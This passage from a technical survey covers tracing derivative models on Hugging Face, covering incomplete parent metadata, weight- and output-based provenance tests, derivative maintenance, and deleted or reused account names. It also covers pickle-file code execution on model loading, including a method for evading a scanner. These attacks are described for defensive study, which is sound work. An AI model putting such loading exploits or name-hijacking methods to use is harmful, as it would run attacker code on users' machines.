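Of the 378 models, 177 had a parent recorded, and the entry was correct for 172 of them (97.2%). The other 201 had no parent recorded, but 79 of these were derivatives. Of the 251 derivatives with either a correct entry or none, 172 (68.5%) had a correct entry. Google's own gemma-2b-it had no entry, so the gaps are not confined to hobbyists' models.

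The record of parents may be slightly more accurate than 97.2%. The researchers marked one entry as wrong even though it listed the right parent, Qwen3-0.6B, because it called a format conversion a fine-tune. The paper also gives two different figures for how much is missing, "about one-third" and "roughly 20%". Both probably come from the same 79 models, which are 31% of the 251 derivatives and 21% of the whole sample.

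If the same rates held across the hub, about 240,000 derivatives would have been missing from the June 2025 trees. But the sample covers only popular text models, and less popular models may be worse documented. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's. However, about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording suggests a program wrote them, and such programs may fill in the parent's name more reliably than people do.

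Even when an owner names a model's parent, the name may not identify it. Every model has a permanent internal identifier, but Stalnaker and colleagues never saw an owner use one to refer to a parent. Owners use readable names, which stop matching when somebody renames a model or an account. In 16,477 cases, they gave the parent's name without its owner's, so "roberta-base" could mean the well-known model from Facebook or any of 39 others with that name. The researchers couldn't match 2,501 references to any model, and owners listed 675 models as their own parents.

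The kind of relationship is often missing too. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of 317,133 language models had no label for how the owner had made them. They could trace 31,795 chains using the existing labels, and 131,788 after a classifier had filled in the missing ones. Anyone planning a correction needs this information, because remaking a quantised copy takes only a conversion program, while remaking a fine-tune takes training data and computing time.

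Missing parents matter more in longer chains. Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model, a second person merges the result with another model, and a third quantises the merge. To trace the quantised copy back to the original base, a researcher needs all three owners to have named the right parent. If each did so with probability 0.685, independently of the others, the chance of a complete record would be

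0.685³ ≈ 0.32.

The 68.5% comes from only 251 derivatives, so the true rate for popular text models could plausibly be from 63% to 74%. That would put the three-step figure between 25% and 41%.

It is also doubtful that the cards in a chain are filled in independently of one another. If they were, a 40-step chain would have a complete record only about once in 3.7 million cases, yet the Command R chain has one, probably because a single person or script filled in every card. If instead the owners in a chain either all named their models' parents or all left the field blank, 68.5% of three-step chains would have complete records. The real share is probably between 32% and 68.5% for popular text models, and is unknown for other models.

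When the owner of a model in the middle of a chain leaves the field blank, that model becomes the root of a separate recorded tree that includes the models below it. Some of the 20,208 trees with five models or fewer are therefore probably broken-off branches of larger ones. If Mistral AI warned the owner of every model in its recorded tree, it would miss the owners of models in any branches that had broken off from it.

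## Finding derivatives that do not name their base model

Mistral AI could still find many of the owners whom such a warning would miss. A derivative's weights and answers usually resemble those of its base model, even when the model card doesn't name the base model. Researchers have built tests that compare weights, using the model files that a public hub provides, and tests that compare answers, which require only a way to send the model text and read its reply.

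### Testing whether two models have a common origin

A network trained from scratch starts with random weights, so the units in two such networks end up in unrelated orders, even if both networks learn the same task. Unit 17 in a layer of one network has no particular connection with unit 17 in the same layer of the other. Fine-tuning rarely disturbs the order, so a derivative's unit 17 still resembles its parent's.

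In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test. For each layer, a program pairs the units of one model with the most similar units of the other, then calculates the rank correlation between the two orders. The correlation is close to 1 if units pair with those in the same position, and close to 0 if the pairing is a random shuffle. Statisticians know how often a random shuffle produces any given correlation, so the program can calculate an exact p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that high between independently trained models. It then combines the p-values from all the layers.

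Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's language model Llama-7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the test identified all of them, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test correctly classified them as independent.

The result is the same for two siblings as for a parent and child. It is still enough for a developer who wants to issue a warning about every descendant of a root model, since any model that shares the root's origin descends from it. But if teknium's training introduced the flaw, the developer also has to know which of the related models descend from teknium's model.

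### Reconstructing the tree

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, developed a method called MoTHer that works out the whole tree from weights. It first measures the distance between every two models, averaged over their L layers:

d(u, v) = (1/L) Σ ‖u_l − v_l‖.

Models from different trees are far apart, so the program can sort the collection into trees. Within a tree, a parent and child tend to be closest. To identify the parent, the program compares the two models' kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. In the researchers' experiments, kurtosis rose during general pretraining and fell during fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model should have a lower value than its parent. The user has to specify which kind of training took place. The program then chooses the parent–child arrows that connect all the models with the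 smallest total distance, counting a penalty for each arrow that contradicts the kurtosis comparison.

MoTHer placed 83% to 100% of the arrows correctly on four collections of 105 image models that the researchers had trained themselves. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower accuracy on three families from Hugging Face, with 33% for the Qwen2.5-0.5B family, 19% for Llama-3.2-1B and 51% for Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator.

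The same paper describes a method that raised these figures to 79%, 80% and 85%, mostly by using patterns in how people use the hub. In more than 400,000 recorded relationships, the parent was uploaded first 99.73% of the time, and 99.41% of quantised models had no children. The method therefore looks for parents only among older models and never treats a quantised copy as a parent. Without the rule about quantised copies, accuracy for the Llama family fell to 37%, because a quantised copy is almost exactly as far from every other model as its original is.

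These regularities come from models whose owners named a parent, and may be weaker among the rest. Upload dates also don't always show which model came first. Laufer and colleagues note that Hugging Face gave every model created before 2 March 2022 that date. If a base model is removed and uploaded again, the new copy will also have a later date than the models already derived from it.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, found a way to determine direction without dates, using a third model from the same family. Suppose a parent has two children. Seen from the parent, the children usually lie in unrelated directions, because their owners trained them for different purposes. Seen from one child, the parent and the other child lie in similar directions, because the way to the sibling leads back past the parent. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two children's changes,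 and λ the size of the first child's change divided by the size of the second's. The cosine of the angle between the other two models is then

- ρ, seen from the parent
- (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ), seen from the first child.

If the changes are unrelated and equally large (ρ = 0, λ = 1), the two values are 0 and about 0.71, so the program picks the model with the lower value as the parent. The rule works whenever ρ is less than λ/2. It can fail if the program compares a lightly trained child with a heavily trained sibling that changed in a similar direction.

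Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models in 16 families and correctly identified which model was the parent in 95.3% of parent–child pairs. A variant that compares only the main patterns of change identified the root of all 16 families. The evaluation took about eight hours on one graphics processor, but the researchers already knew which models belonged to each family.

### Comparing outputs

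*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that does not need the models' weights. The tester sends the same unfinished sentences to the suspect model and a candidate base, and counts how often both continue with the same token (a word or part of a word). Sentences with an obvious continuation are useless because nearly every model would continue them the same way. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester also counts how often the suspect agrees with control models, which are similar in purpose to the candidate but are not ancestors of the suspect.

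For example, suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 420 of 1,000 prompts, and with three controls on 250, 330 and 370. If μ is the candidate's share of agreements, μᵢ a control's share, and m the average of the two, the standard formula for comparing two proportions over T prompts is

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m)/T).

Each z gives a p-value, here the probability of a gap this large if the suspect agreed with both models equally often. Using several controls raises the chance that at least one gap is a fluke, so the tester uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a stricter limit for the smaller ones.

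| Control | Agreements with the suspect | z | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 8.05 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.017 |
| B | 330 | 4.16 | 0.00002 | 0.025 |
| C | 370 | 2.29 | 0.011 | 0.05 |

All three p-values are below their limits, so the test reports the candidate as the base. With only 300 prompts and the same percentages, the p-value for control C would be 0.105 and the test would report nothing.

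The 5% error limit applies only to the claim that the suspect agrees more with the candidate than with any control. This closer agreement could have other causes, such as similar training data, so using more prompts can make the verdicts less reliable. On the larger of two collections that Nikolić and colleagues tested, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of real pairs found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of reported pairs that were real from 95% to 92%. The extra prompts also revealed slight resemblances between unrelated models.

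The two collections had over 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters. Across both, the test found 80–90% of real pairs using 3,000 prompts per model, and 90–95% of the pairs it reported were real. Accuracy was similar with about 500 prompts per model when the prompts were ones on which the known models disagree. The choice of controls matters a great deal. With four random controls, fewer than 10% of reported pairs in the larger collection were real. When Li and colleagues ran the test on their own models, it found 146 of 160 real pairs and reported one false match among 2,400 unrelated pairs.

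The test identifies at most one base, but *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to find all of a model's ancestors in a pool of candidates. The program checks whether any candidate is unusually close to the model by comparing the closest candidate with the closest one found after randomly swapping the candidates' scores on each prompt. If one stands out, the program moves it to a list of probable ancestors and repeats the check on the rest until none stands out.

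Qiu and colleagues drew their examples from 455 models of up to about 3 billion parameters. When a pool of 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the list of predicted ancestors included both in 96% of trials and averaged 2.1 models. This took up to 100,000 prompts per model. Writing the prompts cost $22.14, which does not include the computation needed to run them on every model.

They also prove that, as the number of prompts grows without limit, the list will contain every true ancestor with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. But the proof defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest average distance from the suspect. In their measurements, a parent is usually closer than a grandparent, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the grandparent. The 96% result is better evidence of how the method handles longer chains.

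### Where the tests fail

Heavy retraining affects output tests more than weight tests. Zhu and colleagues used a weight test to link several models to Llama 2, including one that had been trained on 750 billion more tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2's original training used. Qiu and colleagues compared outputs and found that agreement on the next token falls with each generation of fine-tuning. Agreement still distinguished a model's grandparents from unrelated models, but less clearly than it distinguished its parents.

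*modelDNA* can compare even quantised files with possible base models. It first converts samples of a GGUF file back to ordinary numbers. For a 4-bit copy of Mistral AI's model, the cosine similarity was 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

A derivative with a changed architecture is harder to trace because its layers no longer match the base model's one to one. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that matches units by how they respond to text. They used it to find which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had kept in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. The test has no exact error guarantee, but its results for 141 pairs of independent models were distributed much like true p-values. It also works if someone has reordered the units to hide a model's origin, which defeats the first test. Most owners who leave the base_model field blank are probably not hiding anything,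 so the simpler first test should usually be enough.

Merges have several parents, which MoTHer's trees do not allow. The atlas method of Horwitz and colleagues accepts several parents, but only finds them if merging software has recorded them in the model card. *modelDNA* can estimate the proportions of a merge by finding the weighted average of candidate parents that best fits the merged weights, with shares that add up to one. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the true ones. But somebody has to suggest the right candidates first, and these are often obscure fine-tunes.

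Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, leaves no trace of the teacher's weights in the student. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a weight test that separates fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from distilled models, which it treats as unrelated to their teachers. That is correct about ancestry, but a distilled model could still inherit a flaw through its teacher's outputs. A weight test on teknium's model would identify Mistral AI's model as its base, but not any model that generated its synthetic training data.

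### Scanning a whole hub

About 1.8 million models on Hugging Face had no recorded parent in February 2026. To find derivatives of well-known models, one can compare each of these models with a short list of bases. *modelDNA* has a list of 37, which requires 67 million comparisons of small files, whereas comparing every model with every other would require about 1.6 trillion.

Reading the models takes longer than comparing them. *modelDNA* downloads only the same scattered portions of each model, 100–300 MB instead of about 15 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters. This takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer and produces a 1.5 MB fingerprint. At that rate, 100 computers could fingerprint all 1.8 million models in 25 days, and five could keep up with 100,000 new models a month. These estimates are rough because models vary in size and many are not language models, the only kind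 the tool covers.

Accuracy is a bigger concern than cost. In tests on 15 models, *modelDNA* found the right base for all 13 that had one on its list, and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with other bases. But with only 107 comparisons, the true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3%. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,800 false matches for each base in a full scan. Rechecking matches with Zhu and colleagues' test could remove most of the false ones, because its p-values for related models are small enough to stand out among millions of comparisons.

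Output tests require too much computation for a first pass. Someone would have to download and run every model in full, and giving each one 3,000 prompts would produce 5.4 billion answers. Horwitz and colleagues consider running every model infeasible at this scale. Output tests are more useful for models that companies offer online without releasing the weights. *Stemma* (2026) describes such a test for a developer who has full access to the base model but can only read the suspected derivative's replies.

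No one has published a scan of the whole hub, but a search for one model's derivatives would be much smaller. Mistral AI could first read the list of layers in the first few kilobytes of each model file and exclude models whose layers differ in shape from the base model's. If 50,000 undeclared models remained, ten computers could fingerprint them in about a week. The search would miss derivatives with a changed architecture, private copies and deleted models.

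## Who maintains derivative models after release

Tracing a derivative to its owner helps only if the owner is still willing to change it. Hugging Face keeps a public history of commits (saved changes) for each repository, and several research groups have used these histories to estimate how much maintenance models get.

### Commit histories up to 2023

*Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Franch and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 380,000 models, including originals and derivatives, using data from November 2023. The median model had three commits and one author. The median time between commits was 27 minutes, so most commit histories probably cover a single uploading session. The mean was 52.6 days, because a minority of owners came back much later.

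The researchers then divided the models into two groups with a method called k-means clustering. It treats each model as a point xᵢ, whose coordinates are the model's measurements, and looks for the two centres, c₁ and c₂, that minimise the total squared distance from each point to the nearer centre:

Σ min(‖xᵢ − c₁‖², ‖xᵢ − c₂‖²).

The study used six measurements to sort models into two groups, and called the busier group "high maintenance". A program guessed a centre for each group, then assigned every model to the nearer centre and moved each centre to the average of its group. It repeated these two steps until the groups stopped changing.

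| Group average | High maintenance (62,818 models) | Low maintenance (319,477 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 28.7 | 3.0 |
| Commits per month | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Average days between commits | 8.0 | 61.2 |
| Longest gap without a commit, in days | 170.7 | 255.9 |
| Authors | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Discussions closed | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The low-maintenance group contained 83.5% of the models. But k-means returns two groups whatever the data look like, and the procedure does not check whether anyone maintains the models in the more active group. Even in that group, the longest period without a commit averaged nearly six months.

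Automatic uploads also look like maintenance. Training software can upload a new copy of the weights to the hub at regular intervals. Suppose a program makes 60 commits in one afternoon and the owner never returns. The model has twice as many commits as the high-maintenance average, with very short gaps between them, so the method would probably put it in that group. Castaño and colleagues warn that such commits give an "illusion of high maintenance", and one repository had 97,237 commits.

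They also ran a classifier on the messages attached to 2.76 million commits. It labelled 89.3% as perfective (improvements and routine updates), 6.1% as adaptive (new features or variants) and only 2.46% as purely corrective. The corrective share is a poor measure of how often owners repair models. One of the paper's examples of a corrective commit fixes a typo, while "update pytorch_model.bin" counts as perfective even if the owner was replacing faulty weights. They checked 125 labels by hand and agreed with 86% of them, so the true share of such a small category could be quite different.

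*How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) followed up with finer categories for the same 2023 data. It used a language model to sort 235,128 commits from 50,000 models. The most common labels were training infrastructure (31%), output data (31%) and project metadata (27%). These labels show which part of a project changed, but not whether the change corrected a flaw.

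### New versions in new repositories

Software developers usually mark a corrected version with a new number. On Hugging Face, model owners can do something similar by attaching a tag, such as "v1.0", to a commit. Castaño and colleagues found tagged releases for only about 550 of the 380,000 models, or one in 700.

Some owners put a version number in the model's name. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) found one in the names of 3,471 of 52,227 language models (6.64%). About two thirds of these were whole numbers, such as v1 or v2, and the rest had a decimal, such as v1.2. In ordinary software, changing the first number signals a bigger change than changing the second. The study found no significant difference between whole-number and decimal versions in the kinds of change made to the models. This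 suggests that owners often choose the numbers arbitrarily, and a user can't tell from "v2" whether the owner fixed anything.

Owners also tend to publish each new version in a new repository, so someone may be actively developing a series of models without updating the older ones. Version 1 would look unmaintained by commit count, and its existing derivatives don't benefit from version 2. However, the owner is still available to answer bug reports, so version 1 is out of date but not necessarily orphaned.

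Weights can also change without announcement. Ajibode and colleagues compared file fingerprints between commits and counted 524,419 changes to weight files. Most of these probably weren't new releases, since a training program may save many intermediate copies. Still, a user who loads a model by name can receive different weights from the ones they tested.

### Updates in 2025

Chen and colleagues found an update rate of 8.0% for all models over 17 weeks in 2025. They counted a model as updated if it had a commit after the initial upload that changed more than the documentation and had a word such as "update", "checkpoint" or "fix" in its title. By that rule, owners updated 37,685 of the 540,838 derivatives (7.0%). The rate was 8.7% for merges, 7.2% for fine-tunes and adapters, and 5.7% for quantised copies.

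The paper gives separate totals for parents and derivatives, and some models are both. Subtracting the overlap shows how the rate depends on a model's position in its tree:

| Position | Models | Updated in 17 weeks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of a tree | 25,184 | 8,592 | 34% |
| Derivative with derivatives of its own | 24,464 | 5,074 | 21% |
| Derivative with none | 516,374 | 32,611 | 6.3% |
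| Not in any recorded tree | 1,251,376 | 99,168 | 7.9% |

Owners updated about a third of root models, but only one in sixteen derivatives that had no derivatives of their own. If a root model has a flaw, its developer may well correct it, but most of the models that inherited the flaw belong to people who rarely update them. Popularity probably explains part of the difference. In the 2023 data, high-maintenance models averaged 11,390 downloads, compared with 241 for low-maintenance models.

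Even the 7% may overstate how many derivatives get real maintenance. People added an average of 27,311 models a week, so roughly a quarter of the models on the hub were less than 17 weeks old by the end, and some of their updates were probably automatic checkpoints or the last steps of uploading. The 7% could also be too low, because the rule doesn't count owners who replaced the weights under a title without one of the chosen words.

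The figure also covers ordinary activity, so it doesn't predict how owners would react to a serious warning. On npm, developers who had to update by hand were more than twice as likely to install a security patch as an ordinary update. Model owners might also give serious flaws priority over routine updates.

A model can also stop working while its files stay the same, because the software around it changes. *Bolo* (2026), which proposes a hub of verified models, reports that many models with above-average downloads failed when run with Hugging Face's official example code. Image classifiers most often failed with import errors, which mean that a program can't load software it needs. The errors don't show whether the models ever worked with that code, so neglect may explain only some of them.

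### How to recognise an orphaned model

Miller and colleagues' activity test for npm packages doesn't work for most models because they never had an active period. A notice from the owner that a model is no longer maintained would work as well on a model card as on npm, but an owner who has lost interest may never write one.

An unanswered bug report is more direct evidence that a model is unmaintained, but few models have any reports. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected data on 1,122,334 models up to December 2024. Of these, 94,997 (8.5%) had a comment or a pull request, which is a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. The other 91.5% had nothing for an owner to answer, so the lack of replies doesn't show whether they are maintained.

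Among models with at least 100 days of activity, comments fell sharply over about the first 50 days and then stayed low. The decline was steeper for models with larger communities. Choksi and colleagues suggest that users move on to newer models, and that developers would rather use their computing resources for a new model than for updating an old one. If someone finds a flaw in a model's second year, few people may still be reading its discussion page.

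Replies to users don't always come from the model's owner. One Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments on Whisper-large-v2, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. By contrast, the maintainer of Geneformer, a model for analysing gene activity, answered users' requests for code and data.

Unmerged pull requests are another possible sign that a model is unmaintained. Hugging Face's conversion tool saves a model's weights in the safer safetensors format and opens a pull request with the new file, which the owner only has to accept. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined 43,596 of these requests and found that most developers ignored them.

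That is a poor response to a ready-made security improvement, but it is weaker evidence of abandonment than ignoring a report of a serious flaw would be. Anyone can run the tool on anyone else's public model, so many owners never asked for the change, and some may have distrusted a large file from a bot.

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) compared 28 software projects (five active, 22 inactive and one archived) and found that the time taken to resolve issues did not clearly separate active projects from inactive ones. The number of closed issues differed more, with a median of 16 for active projects and 0 for inactive ones. Most models on a hub would also have 0 closed issues, because they have no issues to close.

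A researcher could instead check whether the owner's account has been active recently anywhere on the hub. This would correctly treat the owner of versions 1 and 2 as present. But scripts can also make an account look active. TensorBlock, a company with three team members on Hugging Face, has 4,947 models listed there. The list gives the same update date, 27 January, for quantised copies of several older models. This looks like a batch edit, though the list doesn't show what changed.

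When somebody asks for a name that another account holds, the code-hosting company GitLab has to decide whether that account is idle. Under GitLab's *Name Squatting Policy*, logging in after the request doesn't count as activity, and the holder has to reply that they want to keep the name. A model hub could similarly ask owners whether they still maintain a model.

Each of these signs suggests a possible definition of an orphaned model:

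| A model is orphaned if… | Models it could classify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| the owner has posted a notice | only those with a notice | misses owners who leave silently |
| it has had no substantive update for a set period | all | includes finished models |
| a bug report or pull request has gone unanswered | about 8.5% at most | misses models nobody has asked about |
| the owner's account has been inactive for a set period | all | scripts can hide an owner's absence |
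| the owner doesn't answer a direct question | all whose owners are reachable | somebody has to ask, and messages get lost |

Users need to know whether anyone would act on a flaw, and asking directly comes closest to finding out. Without answers, the share of orphaned derivatives is unknown.

### When a prolific uploader stops

A few accounts publish thousands of derivatives, so one person's departure could leave many models unmaintained at once. TheBloke's quantised models show how much users can come to depend on a single uploader. The blog post *theBloke's Impact* (maddes8cht, September 2023) described the account as the unofficial first choice for such files and said that nobody else offered a complete set of quantised versions for every available model.

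TheBloke's account page on Hugging Face was still online in June 2026, with a badge for the site's paid PRO plan, but this shows only that the account exists. The unchanged files in the OpenHermes repository don't show that it has been abandoned, since a quantised copy may need no further work. A good case study would need the date of the last upload, the owner's replies to later bug reports, and the number of people still downloading the files. The studies of maintenance described here don't include this information for TheBloke.

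Quantised copies are easy to replace. Anyone with the parent's weights and a conversion program can make a new set, and mradermacher had already published one for teknium's model. Getting people to switch is harder, because programs that name the old repository will keep downloading the old files until their users update the name.

### Deleted base models

Some owners delete their models. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 6,190 deletions a week, including 127 base models, which are models that others were derived from. About 75 of those 127 were themselves derivatives of other models. If that rate held for a year, about 13% of base models would disappear. The researchers compared weekly lists of public models, so the count may include some that owners had renamed or made private.

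These 127 models had 299 direct derivatives. If 41% of those were adapters, the share in Wei and colleagues' 2026 census, the deletions would disable about 120 adapters a week for anyone without a saved copy of the base model.

A fine-tuned model still runs without its base model, but it becomes harder to correct. A developer who has the original base weights can subtract θ_base from θ_child to recover δ, the change made by fine-tuning, and try adding δ to a corrected base. A developer who has only θ_child can't separate δ from the base weights. Chen and colleagues recommend that developers keep their own copies of important root models where the licence allows it, which would preserve the weights needed to calculate δ.

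People sometimes delete models by accident. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Delete organizations / models from the Hub*, users who had misnamed their accounts asked staff to delete them so they could start over. One user then had to re-upload a Persian version of GPT-2 because the organisation containing it had also disappeared.

### Reused account names

After an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name. Unit 42, the security research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that if a stranger takes the name and publishes files under a model's old title, programs that request the model only by owner and title will download the stranger's files. The team found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose owners' names were available to register. In tests, it showed that Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues were also exposed, and that code in a replacement model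 could run on the machine that loaded it.

The change is harder to notice if the original owner has transferred the model to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. If the owner later deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes precedence over the redirect, and users see no interruption.

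Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks people from deploying them. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it described no fix by either company and wrote that the risk still existed. Hugging Face could permanently reserve the names of deleted accounts, but it would then need a way for people like those in the forum thread to reclaim their own names.

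Unit 42 advises users to specify an exact commit when they load a model, or to keep a checked copy in storage they control. Both measures also prevent users from automatically receiving later corrections, as pinning a software package does.

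## Flaws in model files and settings, and how they are corrected

Owners can correct flaws in a model's files and settings without retraining it, and sometimes the developers of the loading software can do it for them.

### How loading a model can run code

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and Python carries them out when a program loads the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions into those that import a function, those that call one, and those that alter an existing object. In the simplest attack, the file imports the function that runs operating-system commands, then calls it with the attacker's command, which runs while the model is still loading.

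Pickle has these instructions so that developers can save complicated objects as well as numbers. Safetensors stores much less. As Casey and colleagues describe it, a safetensors file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists the name and data type of each table of numbers. The rest is the numbers, so there is nowhere to put an instruction. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, an outside security audit allowed Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI to make it their default format for saved models.

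A fine-tune doesn't normally inherit malicious instructions from its parent's pickle file. Fine-tuning loads the parent's weights into memory, changes them, and saves the result to a new file. If the new file is in safetensors format, it can hold only the numbers. Even a new pickle file would not usually contain the attacker's instructions, because Python writes it from the objects in memory, but its users would still depend on a format that can run code. The fine-tuner is still exposed, because loading the parent's file runs any malicious instructions in it. Anyone who re-uploads the parent's files unchanged passes the instructions on.

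Some repositories also contain ordinary Python files. Developers of models with unusual architectures include code that standard software lacks, and users let it run by setting the trust_remote_code option. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, analysed about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model hubs. Saving the weights as safetensors doesn't remove this code, and a fine-tune may need its own copy to work. A flaw in the code can therefore persist in derivatives, as flaws do in copied source files.

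Pickle is still in use. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month in the two years to March 2025. *PickleBall* (2025) points out that owners often keep the pickle file after adding a safetensors version, so many of these downloads may have used the safer file instead.

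### Flagged models and their derivatives

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The flags cover files that may run code when loaded, backdoors built into a network's structure, and unsafe operations that run while the model is in use. The researchers used the base_model field to find the flagged models' parents and children.

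Only 136 of the flagged models (0.8%) had a recorded child. Together they had 419 children, of which 43 (10%) were also flagged. In a separate count, 3,765 of the flagged models had a named parent, and 57 of those had a flagged parent. Using 57 instead of 43 as the number of flagged children raises the share to about 14%.

The counts of 43 and 57 should in principle be the same, because both count flagged models whose parent is also flagged. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The two searches may have recognised different kinds of relationship, or some models may have disappeared between the searches. The 10% figure is safer to use because its numerator and denominator come from the same search.

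The figure may still be too low, because scanners had not checked every child model. One of the flagged models, a sentiment classifier published by the user lxyuan, had 24 fine-tuned child models. Most of these had no scan result, and only four had moved to safetensors.

A flag also doesn't prove that a model is malicious. Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, and it wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25%). These included all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". Scanners miss real attacks too. ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, missed every example of one attack, in which a pickle file edits Python's numbered list of importable functions and then imports a dangerous one by its number.

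Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 1.5% had a flagged parent. Some parents may not have been scanned, but in most cases the derivative's owner probably introduced the flaw, for example by saving the weights as a pickle file. Correcting the parent would not help those derivatives.

Flagged models probably reach more people through software than through derivatives. Nguyen and colleagues found 21,313 references to 3,757 of them (22%) across 5,040 public GitHub projects. They also found 657 of the models in 1,239 Spaces, which are web applications hosted on Hugging Face. Software packages are another route, and the projects that referred to flagged models had 185 of these, mostly container images. Hugging Face made the most frequently mentioned model for automated tests, so the number of references overstates the use in finished products.

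To see whether the references were dangerous, the researchers examined how Python programs loaded 289 of the flagged models. They found 553 places where a program loaded a model in a way that matched its reported flaw. In 533 of these, the flaw could run code during loading. The loading function had no safeguard in 272 of those cases, and in the other 261 the developer had left out or disabled one. The researchers read the programs without running them, so they can't say how many would execute harmful code.

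### Converting repositories one at a time

Casey and colleagues report that by August 2024, repository owners had merged 13.9% (about 6,100) of the pull requests from Hugging Face's safetensors conversion tool and left 83.5% (about 36,400) open. The requests covered 35,094 repositories.

Owners merged 12.7% of the requests from 2023 and 30.6% of those from 2024, even though they had had less time to respond to the newer ones. When Hugging Face's own staff made the request, owners merged 93%. Casey and colleagues take this as a sign that outside developers trust the tool less, but staff may also have chosen repositories whose owners they knew or worked with.

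Merging adds a safetensors file without deleting the pickle file. Among older repositories that had adopted safetensors, 98.7% still had their old PyTorch files. If that rate applied to all the merged requests, only about one request in 550 would have led to a repository without the old file:

0.139 × (1 − 0.987) ≈ 0.0018.

Programs that prefer safetensors will skip the old file, but a program that requests it by name will still open it.

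Some owners had good reasons to hesitate. In the few pull requests with real discussion, developers wanted to check that the converted model still worked. Some reported corrupted files or worse performance, and one found that the converted file behaved like the original model instead of the fine-tuned one. In February 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer also showed that an attacker could hijack the conversion service, because the service had to load unsafe files to convert them.

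An open pull request can still be useful because Hugging Face stores each proposed change as a separate revision, and users can load the converted weights by requesting that revision. But they have to know the revision exists and trust whoever made it.

### Changing the loading software

PyTorch, a software library many model developers use, can also make old pickle files safer to open. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes its weights_only option, which accepts tables of numbers and simple data types and blocks the file from importing other functions. Users had to turn this option on themselves until PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, made it the default.

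This change protects users of both orphaned and maintained models, as long as they upgrade PyTorch and open the files in the standard way. It works even for pickle files uploaded years earlier.

Some programs will remain exposed after an upgrade because their developers turned the protection off. For example, Nguyen and colleagues describe a research project that downloads a flagged model and loads it with weights_only set to false. But their 261 cases also include programs that don't mention a safeguard. Those that omit PyTorch's weights_only option would be safer with version 2.6 or later, so fewer than 261 may still be exposed.

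Stricter loading can also stop harmless models from working. Qin and colleagues report that *PickleBall*'s restricted loader rejected 51 of 252 harmless models (20%). These included 36 of 51 YOLO models, which detect objects in images and often need functions outside the loader's approved list. Users may then turn the restriction off, particularly if the model's owner no longer answers requests for a compatible file.

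Safer loaders can also have flaws. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in loading features that their developers had presented as secure, and each could let an attacker run code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, another machine-learning library. Keras stores the description of a network in JSON, a plain data format, but an attacker can exploit the step in which the loader turns that description into working objects. Once Keras's developers fix such a flaw, users of the new version are protected from it whatever model they load.

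### A correction to Phi-4 that needed correcting

Prompt templates and tokenizer settings are harder to correct centrally because the right values differ between models. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, a 2026 study of user-reported failures in open models, attributes 51 failures, about 7% of the total, to defects in tokenizers and text processing.

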